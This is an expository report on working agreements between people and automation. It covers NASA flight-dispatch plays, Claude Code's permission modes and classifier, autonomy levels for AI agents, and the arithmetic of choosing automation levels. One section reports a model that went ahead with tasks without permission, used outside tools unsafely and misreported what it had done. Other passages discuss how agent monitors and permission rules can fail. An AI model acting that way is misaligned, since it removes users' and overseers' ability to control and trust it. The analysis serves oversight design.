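In the fourth experiment, five dispatchers and five pilots each monitored a fleet of aircraft with a program that recommended airports for flights that had to divert. They found the program useful, but one participant was "not always sure what the tool was prioritizing" and so relied more on personal judgement. Operators could already change how much weight the program gave to each factor, but this evidently did not make its priorities clear enough to that participant.

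As the researchers added automation, participants said they distrusted it and were unsure of the reasons for its advice. NASA responded with a new design that drew on crew resource management, which trains airline crews to work as a team. The design had three principles: the software shows its reasons, the operator and the software can each give the other information, and the operator directs the work. Working agreements are part of the third principle.

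### What a play contains

Like the plays in the Dutch warship concept, NASA's are plans made before the mission. Each play assigns tasks to the person and the machine, and the person calls it up by name. NASA took the approach from Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who had borrowed it from sport, where a team that has rehearsed a play needs to hear only its name. When a passenger is sick, a dispatcher can likewise choose "Medical Emergency" instead of giving a series of separate instructions.

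Shively, Lachter and colleagues (2018), in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, compare working agreements with airlines' standard operating procedures, which allow pilots who have never met to fly together. In one of their examples, the software follows a route alone until it detects a possible hazard, then prompts the pilot to decide whether to proceed. An agreement could also specify how much a new route must save before the software suggests it, so that the crew doesn't get a proposal every time the wind shifts. Shively and colleagues suggest setting these terms in a briefing, where a crew would discuss such matters with a human colleague.

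Plays are a kind of adaptable automation, so the dispatcher has to notice when one is needed. Alerts help her do this. They are red, amber or green according to urgency, and show whether she or someone else is expected to act.

### A diversion to Cheyenne

*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a medical emergency. The dispatcher learns of it from an alert or from the pilot and selects the matching play. This starts the route planner with weights the designers preset for such an event, which favor medical facilities and arrival time over other factors, such as fuel. A checklist appears with the dispatcher's tasks in white and the automation's in blue.

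The planner puts Cheyenne first because a trauma centre is three nautical miles from the airport. Denver is closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre is farther from the runway. The dispatcher can see these facts in a table, in units such as miles, with the weights shown as sliders above it.

Suppose she decides that getting the passenger on the ground quickly matters most. She moves the sliders and runs the planner again. The figures below are invented and use only two factors, each rated from 0 to 10. The planner multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results.

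| Airport | Medical care | Arrival time | Score with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Score with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne | 9 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Denver | 6 | 8 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

With equal weights the airports would tie at 7, so the choice depends on which factor she thinks matters more. If the planner had shown her only the ranking, she couldn't have told whether she disagreed with the facts or the weights behind it.

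Once the dispatcher and the pilot agree on an airport, the dispatcher sends the new route to the cockpit and the pilot asks air traffic control to approve it. The planner doesn't divert the aircraft itself. Battiste and colleagues let operators delegate tasks to the software through plays, but only a human can execute the final action.

Other designs from the same research programme gave the software more authority. *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station for Reduced Crew Operations* (Ho, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) describes software that could work out diversion options and, when safe and appropriate, send new routes to aircraft itself. The 2016 concept includes a more drastic exception, in which a lone pilot approaching Washington switches off the autopilot and turns towards the White House. The onboard software warns him, locks him out of the controls if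 he doesn't respond, and corrects the course. The dispatcher can give him back control.

The airline pilot's prior consent is a poor justification for this lockout because the lockout protects other people from him, though such consent could justify rescuing an unconscious fighter pilot. The airline and its regulator would have to set the lockout term whether or not the airline pilot agreed.

### The experiment with dispatchers

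Brandt and colleagues tested the station with four dispatchers, who had a median of 11 years' experience, and two airline pilots, who each had more than 10,000 flying hours. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant followed up to 30 simulated aircraft in two 50-minute scenarios, one with the new features and one without. Half a dozen events in each scenario required their help, such as an open cargo door or bad weather at the destination.

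Participants could call any of the 13 plays in both scenarios.

| Feature | New station | Comparison station |
|---|---|---|
| Plays and ranked airports | Yes | Yes |
| Checklist | On screen, with tasks in two colours | On paper |
| Facts and weights behind the ranking | Visible | Hidden |
| Adjustable weights | Yes | No |

All six participants preferred the new station. They rated it an average of 8.67 for keeping up with important issues and 8.33 for reducing workload, on a scale where 9 meant a full preference for it. They also liked the electronic checklist, though one wanted the paper version available too.

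Ratings of the planner's advice changed less. When asked whether they would rely on it without hesitation, participants gave an average of 5.67 out of 9 with the features and 5.17 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the features, they were clearly more confident in the diversions they chose themselves (7.83 against 6.33), but nobody reported whether those diversions were better. If they weren't, the new station made participants more confident but no more accurate, which is a failure of calibration.

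In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues (2017) recorded what the same participants did, including where they looked, which was captured by cameras on the displays. Participants spent 59 percent longer on each flight plan change with the features than without them.

| Average seconds per change of flight plan | New station | Comparison station |
|---|---|---|
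| Looking at the planner | 53.6 | 27.5 |
| Looking at the traffic map | 38.0 | 20.7 |
| Looking at other displays | 9.6 | 15.5 |
| Total | 101.2 | 63.7 |

An airliner at 480 knots covers five nautical miles in the extra 37.5 seconds. That delay hardly matters when diverting for bad weather, but it might for a fire. Moving the sliders took up only part of the time. When participants left the sliders alone, they still looked at the planner for 41.9 seconds, probably because they were reading the reasons.

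Participants also rated their workload during the scenarios as lower with the features. Battiste and colleagues cite the eye-gaze data as further evidence of lower workload, but people looked at the planner for almost twice as long, which fits better with participants doing more of their checking in one place and consulting the other displays less. Strybel and colleagues ask whether the extra time led to better decisions, but their data don't show whether it did. Shively (2017) writes in *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task* that the results suggest both potential advantages and disadvantages.

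Five of the six participants used the slider to change the weight for distance in the lavatory fire, while only one changed any weight in the medical emergency. When nearly everyone makes the same correction, the preset weight is probably wrong. An airline could record these corrections and use them to revise the play.

### The cockpit version

NASA then put the plays, planner and alerts on a tablet in a flight simulator. Twelve airline pilots each flew three short scenarios with the full set of features and three without. The emergencies ranged from minor to severe.

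The pilots significantly preferred the version with the features, and *Analysis of Airline Pilots Subjective Feedback to Human Autonomy Teaming* (Cover, Reichlen and colleagues, 2018) likewise reports that their feedback was favourable overall. But they rated their workload, trust and awareness of the situation no differently with the features than without. This is hard to reconcile with Battiste and colleagues' summary, which says the pilots reported less workload and that the features increase trust when it is appropriate and reduce it when it isn't. To show this effect on trust, the researchers would have to compare pilots' trust in good recommendations with their trust in bad ones.

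Measured performance didn't improve either. The pilots took about as long to resolve an emergency with the features as without them, so the delay seen among the dispatchers did not recur. Looking things up in a paper manual also takes time, which may have offset the time spent reading the planner's reasons. Five of the 12 pilots never moved a slider, and two more did so in only one scenario. In the severest emergencies, four pilots accepted the planner's first choice with the features and six without them. That difference is too small to show whether the features helped some pilots find fault with a recommendation.

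### Do plays help?

These experiments can't show whether plays help, because participants had them in both conditions. Only the checklist part of the agreement changed, moving from paper to the screen and gaining its colours. At the same time, participants got the facts behind the ranking and the power to change the weights. A dispatcher who preferred the new station may have liked knowing why the planner chose Cheyenne and cared little about the colours.

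The accounts of the experiment also differ on whether the comparison station showed reasons for the recommended airport. Brandt and colleagues write that the map showed them in both conditions, whereas Strybel and colleagues list them only for the new station.

A clearer test would use four versions of the station: one with the coloured checklist, one with the explanations, one with both and one with neither. Experienced dispatchers could then judge the chosen airports without knowing which version each choice came from. To test plays themselves, the researchers would also need a group that gave the software its instructions one at a time.

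A later NASA experiment left the same gap. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting* (Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024), ten drone pilots each managed four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. The pilots could always call plays, such as sending a drone back to base. In half the trials, an assistant also reported changes in risk and recommended a play. The researchers found no significant difference in performance, workload, awareness or trust, though the pilots showed signs of preferring to have the assistant. Workload was low throughout, so the assistant could do little to reduce it.

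The dispatchers also had limited control over the terms. They could read the division of tasks and change the planner's weights, but the designers had written the plays, and Brandt and colleagues were still working on checklists with varying levels of automation. The experiment therefore tested how people work under terms someone else has written, as most airline staff do with standard procedures. It provides little evidence about the benefits of negotiating one's own terms.

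### What airliners and Mars missions have in common

Tokadlı and Dorneich (2023), in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies to develop human-autonomy teaming requirements*, compared single-pilot flying with space missions beyond low Earth orbit. In both, crews lose human help they now depend on. An airline pilot has no colleague in the next seat, and astronauts near Mars can't get prompt advice from Mission Control because a message can take 20 minutes each way. A crew with a failing air supply couldn't wait 40 minutes for an answer, so the roles of the people and machines on board need to be set beforehand.

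Tokadlı and Dorneich drew on interviews with four pilots and two former astronauts, trials of two prototypes, and 12 recent publications. Twenty pilots flew a simulator with an automated co-pilot that they directed using plays. They used the play display to follow what the co-pilot was doing and why. They were willing to hand over as many tasks as possible but preferred a human colleague.

In the space study, 44 people worked with an assistant in a simulated Mars station. One version of the assistant reported everything through a single text and audio channel, while the other also showed its actions graphically across the interface. Participants resolved problems faster with the single channel when they had little to do, but with the graphical version when they were busy. This supports showing the machine's tasks within a shared checklist, since an operator needs the checklist most when she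 is busy.

The comparison produced 36 requirements. Designers should define each party's role and authority, show shared tasks in the checklists, and have the machine state its abilities and limits so that people know which tasks to give it. Humans should have final authority. Tokadlı and Dorneich note that the requirements still need to be validated in realistic missions.

One requirement is harder to reconcile with the human's final say, because it lets the machine change who does which task, even during the work, provided it notifies the human for "approval or awareness". The human still decides if the machine needs her approval, but if it only has to make her aware, it can take over a task and tell her afterwards, which NASA's dispatch station did not allow. An agreement has to specify which applies to each task, particularly on a spacecraft, where the crew may be asleep when the notice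 arrives.

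## Permission settings for AI agents

An AI coding agent uses a language model to read, write and run code on someone's computer. The user gives it a job in ordinary words, such as "fix the login page", and the agent chooses the steps. Reading a file is harmless, but other steps can delete a week's work or publish a password. Permission settings determine which steps the agent may take without asking. Users can read and change these settings before work begins, so the settings amount to a working agreement. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a good example because Anthropic documents its settings in detail.

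### What runs, what needs approval and what is barred

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six permission modes for Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent can read files but asks before doing almost anything else. A looser mode also lets it edit project files without asking. In plan mode, it studies the code and proposes changes, but normally can't edit anything until the user approves the plan. Another mode, meant for unattended scripts, refuses every action that would otherwise need approval. A fifth skips almost all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only on isolated machines. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, takes the user's place in reviewing the agent's actions.

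According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, which describes the software as of November 2026, new sessions in a terminal or code editor normally start in auto mode. They used to start in Manual mode.

| Action | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project | Runs | Runs |
| Edit an ordinary file in the project | Asks the user | Runs |
| Install software the project already lists | Asks the user | Runs if the classifier finds nothing wrong |
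| Put new code on a live website | Asks the user | Blocked by default |
| Delete files in bulk from cloud storage | Asks the user | Blocked by default |
| Anything on the user's "ask" list | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Anything on the user's "deny" list | Barred | Barred |

Users and their organisations can add rules that allow an action, require a prompt for it or forbid it. The program checks the "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first one that matches. A narrow permission therefore can't create an exception to a broad ban. If a company bars all commands for a cloud service, a developer can't let the agent list the files there by adding an "allow" rule. "Deny" rules apply in every mode, so they set an upper limit on automation.

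Anthropic stresses that the program enforces these rules, not the language model. Instructions in the user's request influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the program permits. Rules about commands depend on how a command is written, so Anthropic advises adding a sandbox, which limits what any command can reach.

The classifier is harder to predict than a list of rules because it is a language model. When it runs on the user's side, it receives the user's messages and most of the agent's proposed actions, but not the contents of files or web pages, so a malicious page can't influence it directly. If it doesn't return a decision, the program blocks the action. The agent can start helper agents, whose actions go through the same checks, much as Neef and colleagues required for the helpers in their command centre.

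### How the settings compare with a full agreement

| Part | In Claude Code | What the settings leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The user, her organisation and the program | Colleagues whose work the agent may affect |
| Task | The user's request, in ordinary language | An agreed test of when the job is done |
| Scope | The project folder and any services listed as trusted | Little, since rules can name single files and commands |
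| Level of automation | The mode, adjusted by rules for particular actions | A veto level |
| Conditions for change | The user switches mode, or repeated blocks bring back the prompts | Any link to the user's workload or the agent's past mistakes |
| Duty to inform | The program reports the actions it has blocked | A duty to report doubts and side effects |
| End | Some approvals last for one session, others indefinitely | A date for reviewing the lasting ones |

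The user can add terms in conversation. If she writes "don't push", meaning the agent mustn't send its changes to the shared copy of the code, the classifier blocks such actions until she lifts the ban. The agent's own judgement that a condition has been met isn't enough to lift it. But in a long session the program condenses earlier messages to save space, and the ban can get lost. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

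Permission has to be more precise than prohibition. A "force push" overwrites the history of a shared project, and telling the agent that it "can force-push" doesn't lift the block. The user has to name the branch, and her approval normally covers only one action. This difference is sensible because the user may lose her work if the classifier applies a vague permission too broadly, whereas applying a vague ban too broadly only loses her some time.

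Auto mode also has a trigger that lowers the level of automation: if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the program goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once she approves the action in question. The trigger responds to the agent's behaviour, whereas the naval system's depended mainly on how busy the officer was. It therefore gives no extra help to a developer who is supervising six agents instead of one.

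Claude Code handles refusals better than COMPACT did in its 2017 trial, where an operator didn't know that a policy was restricting the system. When the classifier blocks an action, the user gets a notification and can find the action in a list, and the agent receives a reason. The settings do less to specify what the agent must report about the actions it does take. Auto mode encourages the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so users may hear least from the agent in the mode that gives it the most freedom.

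How long an approval lasts depends on what it covers. Permission to edit files ends with the session. If the user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, that rule applies to later sessions in the same project until someone removes it.

The change of default raises a question about consent, because a user who never opens the settings now works under terms that Anthropic chose, after a notice that appears once. Many people who had already chosen another mode keep it unless they agree to switch, and that agreement is better evidence of consent than silence. Air traffic controllers get time to learn a new letter of agreement before it takes effect, and users of a coding agent could reasonably expect something similar.

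### How people use the settings

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran Claude Code on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.

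Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. A newcomer approves each step, so rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures alone can't show that experienced users trust the agent as much as it deserves, because they don't measure the agent's mistakes.

Two users can interrupt an agent equally often even though only one is supervising it well. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in ten of every 100 turns, and each user interrupts nine turns. The first user stops eight of the mistakes. The second stops one, and her other eight interruptions come from impatience. In Anthropic's data, users supplied missing context or corrections in 32 percent of interruptions, and in 17 percent they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

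Part of the rise may also come from how Anthropic counted interruptions. A user in Manual mode can reject a bad step when the prompt appears, without interrupting. On automatic approval, she can stop the same step only by interrupting, so her interruption rate rises even if she is no more attentive. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group behind. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same study that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

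The most useful evidence in Anthropic's study comes from its own staff, because it includes how well the agent performed. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Giving the agent more freedom seems to have been reasonable for these staff. But they work for the company that makes the agent, and other users may be slower to notice its weaknesses.

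Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes longer. Only 0.8 percent of all actions appeared to be irreversible, but even a rare irreversible action can matter. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and couldn't see any checks that customers made later.

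Independent data suggest that much of the supervision happens after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, found lower interruption rates for Claude Code, between 3.5 and 5.2 percent of turns, but users objected to the agent's response after about 46 percent of prompts. They objected about equally often whether they shared the coding with the agent or left it all to the agent. Yet code written entirely by the agent introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.2 times the rate of jointly written code. Users with well-calibrated trust would probably have objected more where the code was worse. The two kinds of project may differ in other ways, though, and many vulnerabilities are invisible to someone who only tries out the program.

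Asking for approval at every step doesn't guarantee careful supervision either. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93 percent of permission prompts. If seven in every 100 requests are bad, careful users could produce this rate by refusing exactly those seven, but tired users could also produce it by refusing seven good requests and approving all the bad ones. To find out which is happening, researchers would have to plant harmless but clearly mistaken requests and count how many of them users refuse.

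All of Anthropic's figures date from before auto mode became the default. The share of sessions on automatic approval will now be even harder to interpret, because many users will be using it without having chosen it.

### Contracts and levels for language-model agents

The people affected by an agent's work are often not the people who set its permissions. In *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) suggest treating the allocation of function (the division of tasks between people and machines) as a negotiated contract. The contract would be between the agent that performs a task and the agents, human or artificial, that its performance would affect. For example, a developer whose program depends on a piece of code would have a say before a colleague's agent rewrote it.

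In this scheme, trust has three components: whether a teammate can do the job now, how likely it is to succeed, and whether it keeps to the team's goals and to legal and ethical limits. A task may go to the second-best candidate if the rest of the team distrusts the best one. Baber and colleagues illustrated this with four simulated agents in a maze, scoring their ability at each task from 0 to 3. At helping trapped teammates, one agent scored 3, another 1 and the other two 0. Trust rose and fell as the agents worked. The simulation had no human participants, and the negotiated contract remained a proposal.

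Baber and colleagues also want the whole team to share accountability, including when a person relies too heavily on the machines. That fits poorly with a working agreement, in which the operator is accountable for the task.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) develops the contract idea for large networks of agents that hire one another. Under its main principle, "contract-first decomposition", whoever delegates a job keeps splitting it until someone can check each piece. For example, "Improve the login page" is too vague to check, so a better term would be "Let people log in with an email address, and keep all existing tests passing", because a program can run the tests. Such terms would supply the definition of a finished job that permission settings lack. The approach works less well for matters of taste, such as a logo, where Tomašev and colleagues expect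 people to keep giving feedback.

The contracts would bind both sides, with compensation for cancelled work and clauses for renegotiation. They would also set in advance how often the agent reports. An agent with a poor record would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while one with a good record would work with few checks. The agent would have standing permission for routine work that is easy to undo. It would get access for high-stakes work only for the length of the task, and often only after a person approved. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell, the system would cancel its access immediately.

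Tomašev and colleagues recognise that a good reputation can mislead, because an agent could earn one by accepting only easy jobs. A naval officer who judged a computer by its record on airliners would make the same mistake. The researchers propose separate credentials for separate skills. They present their proposals as a framework to guide later protocols, so the benefits remain untested. They also acknowledge that for short, low-risk jobs, the overhead of negotiation could exceed the value of the work.

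Levels of automation are a simpler way to write an agreement's terms. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what the user does, and uses "operator" for the user's role only at the lowest level. The table adapts the paper's example, in which someone wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
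|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans and directs the work |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the work; the user can take over any part |
| L3 | Consultant | Does the work but asks for the user's views on sources and questions |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone, asking only when it is stuck or needs a password or a sign-off |
| L5 | Observer | Does everything; the user can only watch or switch it off |

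Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a choice the developer makes, separate from how capable the agent is. They propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given setting. A new tool or setting would require a new certificate. Such a certificate resembles an upper bound on automation, but it covers a whole product, which may be too coarse. Using the same labels, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rates Claude Code anywhere from L1 to L4, depending on its mode, so a user would learn little from an L4 certificate about a session in plan mode.

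Feng and colleagues have proposed, but not run, a test to find an agent's level. The agent would first attempt a set of tasks without help, and then a person would do progressively more until it passed. An agent that waits for approval would fail the first round, as it should, but one that asked for approval, got no answer and carried on might pass and be rated L5. The test would reveal this serious fault only if someone read the log. Even a perfect result couldn't prove that an agent would always ask, because the agent might meet a situation the tests didn't include.

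A single level can also blur the difference between what an agent may do and how independently it may do it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates the two. For example, an agent might have permission to help make payments, but its level would determine whether it could only propose a payment (A1), make one after a person approved it (A2), make one alone within set limits (A3), or also delegate the job to other agents (A4). Claude Code's rules and modes are a rough version of this separation.

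Another design, the experimental coding agent *Hedwig*, asks for fewer approvals when the user has approved most earlier requests. In a test with invented user profiles, *Hedwig* (2026) stopped checking low-risk plans with a "permissive" user who had approved 95 percent of requests. It still had to ask before changing security-sensitive files, whatever the user's preferences. This fixed limit is important because an approval rate doesn't show whether the user read the requests. A tired user who approves everything would otherwise get fewer and fewer checks when she needs them most. Feng and colleagues also worry that a misaligned agent could exploit an inattentive user to gain more freedom.

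*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Utrecht and Delft, offers the broadest advice. Its 24 guidelines for teams of people and language-model agents draw on a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 studies. They address the agents, the people who work with them, the designers of the team and the organisation around it. Splitting the advice this way is useful because the company has to fix bad defaults for its users but can't make them read each prompt. A user study with ten further experts suggests that the guidelines can help prevent problems in workplace teams, but it doesn't show how much they would improve a team's results.

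### Agents that overstep their terms

The naval computer could take only a few actions, such as giving an aircraft one of a few labels, but a coding agent can run almost any command. Its user can't foresee every step of an open-ended job, and gives instructions in ordinary language, which the agent may misread. "Clean up the project folder" could mean tidying the code or deleting old files. The agreement between user and agent is therefore incomplete in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's sense, with many more gaps than an agreement about labelling aircraft.

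An agent may exceed its terms as well as misread them. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) repeats the Wall Street Journal's report that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

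The Journal's reporter spoke to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was more likely than its predecessor to go ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done.

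An agent can breach a working agreement by exceeding its authority or by failing to tell the user what it did. Doing both is worse than doing either alone, because a user can't object to an action she doesn't know about. An agent's own report is therefore not enough to show that it kept to the agreement. The program around the agent should keep a separate log, and for important jobs someone should compare the log with the report.

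The Dutch naval system also exceeded its authority when a bug made it overrule officers' decisions. Engineers can usually trace such a bug to particular lines of code and fix them. A language model's tendency to act without authorization comes from its training, and developers can make it rarer but can't prove that it is gone. This is a reason to prefer limits that the program enforces, such as "deny" rules and sandboxes, over instructions that the model has to follow.

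When an enforced limit blocks an action, the agent still has to decide what to do next. The safe course is to give up the task rather than work around the rule, but some alternatives are acceptable, and the agent has to distinguish them from workarounds. For example, an agent that is not allowed to change a live database can reasonably write out the change for the user to review and apply. A model trained to stop too readily would leave many jobs unfinished, and frustrated users might loosen their settings. The agent also has to report that it failed and which rule stopped it, so that the user can decide whether to change the terms.

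## Choosing levels by reliability and cost

Claude Code's auto mode lets an agent edit an ordinary project file but blocks it from deleting cloud storage in bulk. The agent may be equally good at both jobs, but a developer can undo a bad edit in a minute, while a bad deletion may be permanent. Whoever sets the level of automation for a task has to weigh how often the operator and the automation each make mistakes, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much of the operator's time it takes to prevent one.

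Engineers used to divide work between people and machines by simpler rules, which Inagaki (2003) describes in *Adaptive Automation*. Some compared people with machines and gave each task to the better performer, often relying on a list that Paul Fitts edited in 1951. Others automated everything they could and left the rest to the operator, or assigned each task to whichever was cheaper. Parts of the Fitts list are out of date, such as the claim that people are better at remembering large amounts of information. The list also doesn't account for circumstances. For example, an operator who outperforms the machine at the start of a shift may do worse than it after eight hours.

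All these rules lead to static allocation, which Inagaki shows is impractical using the example of steering an airliner and controlling its height. Pilots usually do both jobs during take-off, let the automation control the height in the climb, often hand over both jobs in the cruise, and may take one back for the landing. Permanently assigning each job to either the pilots or the automation would allow four designs, none of which an airline would want.

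### Checking a level's effect on the operator

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a fuller procedure in 2000, along with their four stages of a task. A designer works through it in this order:

1. Propose a level of automation for each stage: gathering information, interpreting it, deciding and acting.
2. Check what that level would do to the operator's workload, her awareness of the situation, her skills and her willingness to keep checking the machine.
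3. Check how reliable the machine is at that stage and what a wrong action would cost.
4. Change the level wherever a check turns out badly, and repeat the checks.

The result can be a range of acceptable levels, like the bounds in the Dutch naval system.

The effects on the operator come first because even a reliable machine needs a capable operator. If a computer identifies 99 aircraft in 100 correctly, an officer has to deal with the hundredth, and she may no longer be able to if she hasn't identified an aircraft herself for a year. She may also have become complacent, assuming all is well without looking.

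Designers can easily misjudge these effects. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes a simulation in which participants supervised a drone and a ground robot while answering messages. The researchers measured awareness by counting how many changes participants noticed on a map. Participants noticed more changes and reported a lower workload when software identified the drone's targets for them, although automation might be expected to make people less aware. They did best when the software identified targets only if they had been missing more than half the changes.

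The timing of help matters too. Earl Wiener called automation "clumsy" if it adds work when the operator is already busy. For example, if air traffic control changes the runway during the last minutes of a descent, the pilots have to reprogram the flight computer when they have the least time for it. Hilburn and colleagues found that military air traffic controllers had a lower workload when a descent-advisory program came on only in heavy traffic than when it ran all the time.

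A designer then has to decide whether a gain in one respect makup for a loss in another. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, states that designers should automate a function only if performance improves without reducing the operator's involvement or awareness. Few high levels of automation would pass that test. Taken literally, it would rule out the Dutch ship's SYSTEM level for airliners, even though a navy might reasonably accept some loss of awareness in that case.

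### How reliable a machine has to be

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo advise designers to use a high level of automation for gathering and interpreting information if necessary, but to keep decision automation moderate unless they can guarantee 100 percent reliability. In high-risk work, the human should take part in the decision and make the final choice. According to Inagaki, a committee of the US National Research Council similarly recommended high automation for gathering and interpreting information in air traffic control, but wanted human controllers to make most decisions.

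The advice follows from how people use recommendations. When a program lists the facts about each option, the operator still has to judge the options herself, so one wrong fact may not mislead her. When it recommends an option, she no longer has to make that judgement and may not see the facts behind it. She may also stop looking for options the program hasn't listed. Rovira and colleagues found that accuracy fell when recommendations were wrong, but not when a plain list of facts was wrong.

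Comparing the errors under each arrangement, including those the operator makes by following bad advice, is a better test than requiring the machine to be 100 percent reliable. The operator who would otherwise decide isn't 100 percent reliable either. If the machine errs in one case in 1,000 and the operator in one in 50, insisting that she decide will cause more mistakes.

There is some evidence on how imperfect an aid can be before it stops helping. In 2007 Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of 20 studies of programs that diagnose problems or warn of them. They put the crossover at a reliability of about 70 percent, below which people did worse with the aid than without it. This is an average over quite different tasks, and simple arithmetic shows why no single figure can hold for all of them. Suppose that good advice raises an operator's accuracy by G percentage points and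 bad advice lowers it by L. If the advice is right in a share p of cases, it helps on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (G + L)

If good advice gains the operator 10 points and bad advice loses her 30, the aid is worth using only if its advice is right more than 75 percent of the time. If she can spot bad advice easily and so loses only 10 points to it, the advice has to be right more than 50 percent of the time. A display that makes the aid's mistakes easier to see can therefore make the aid worth using, even if its accuracy stays the same.

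Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also suggest that a new adaptive system could begin by asking for permission before taking over a task, or by announcing that it will take over unless the operator overrides it. They regard both options as leaving the decision with the operator, but make an exception for specific responses that protect the crew, which may need no permission. In Inagaki's reading of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, however, the human has final authority only up to level five, where the machine waits for approval, and loses it at the next level, where the machine acts unless the human vetoes it. Which description is right depends on whether the operator uses her veto in practice.

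### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A ship's computer labels vessels, and the crew has to spend time correcting each wrong label. We measure both correcting and preventing mistakes in seconds of operator time so that we can add the two together. C is the time it takes to correct one mistake.

The computer mislabels 4 percent of vessels. An officer who sees its suggestion and then decides for herself mislabels 2 percent, and takes 20 seconds over each vessel. At the veto level, she spends five seconds watching each announcement and catches a quarter of the computer's mistakes, so 3 percent get through. The expected cost per vessel is the share of mistakes multiplied by C, plus her time:

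- The officer decides: 0.02C + 20
- The computer acts unless she vetoes it: 0.03C + 5
- The computer acts alone: 0.04C

Letting the computer act alone and giving the officer a veto take the same time on average when 0.04C = 0.03C + 5, so C = 500. The veto level and leaving the decision to the officer are equal when 0.03C + 5 = 0.02C + 20, so C = 1,500. If a mistake wastes less than 500 seconds, or about eight minutes, the computer should act alone. Between 500 and 1,500 seconds, the veto level takes the least time on average, and above 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes, the officer should decide.

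Now suppose she pays less attention and catches only 10 percent of the computer's mistakes. Mistakes then get through in 3.6 percent of all cases, and the veto level costs 0.036C + 5. The table compares the arrangements for three kinds of mistake.

| Cost of one mistake | Officer decides | Veto, 25% caught | Veto, 10% caught | Computer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 s: someone corrects the record | 26 | 14 | 15.8 | **12** |
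| 1,200 s: someone has to trace and contact the vessel | 44 | **41** | 48.2 | 48 |
| 3,600 s: a boat crew goes out for nothing | **92** | 113 | 134.6 | 144 |

With an inattentive officer, the veto level never takes the least total time. It beats the computer alone only when a mistake wastes more than 1,250 seconds, and by then having the officer decide takes less total time. The best choice switches directly from the computer to the officer at C = 1,000, where each takes a total of 40 seconds. In the middle row of the table, the veto level with an inattentive officer is the worst of the three arrangements, although a person nominally supervises every label.

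With the same figures and C = 1,000, the veto level is better than the other two only if she prevents more than five seconds' worth of mistakes per vessel. The computer's mistakes add up to 40 seconds per vessel, so she has to catch more than one in eight. Below that rate, her organisation should either give her the decision and the time to make it, or let the computer act alone and use her time elsewhere. The organisation can measure her rate by planting harmless mistakes, though a rate measured in her first week may not hold in her tenth.

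Giving her the decision helps only if she judges each suggestion herself. If she approved every suggestion after looking at it for 20 seconds, the arrangement would cost 0.04C + 20, which is more than the computer alone would cost at any value of C.

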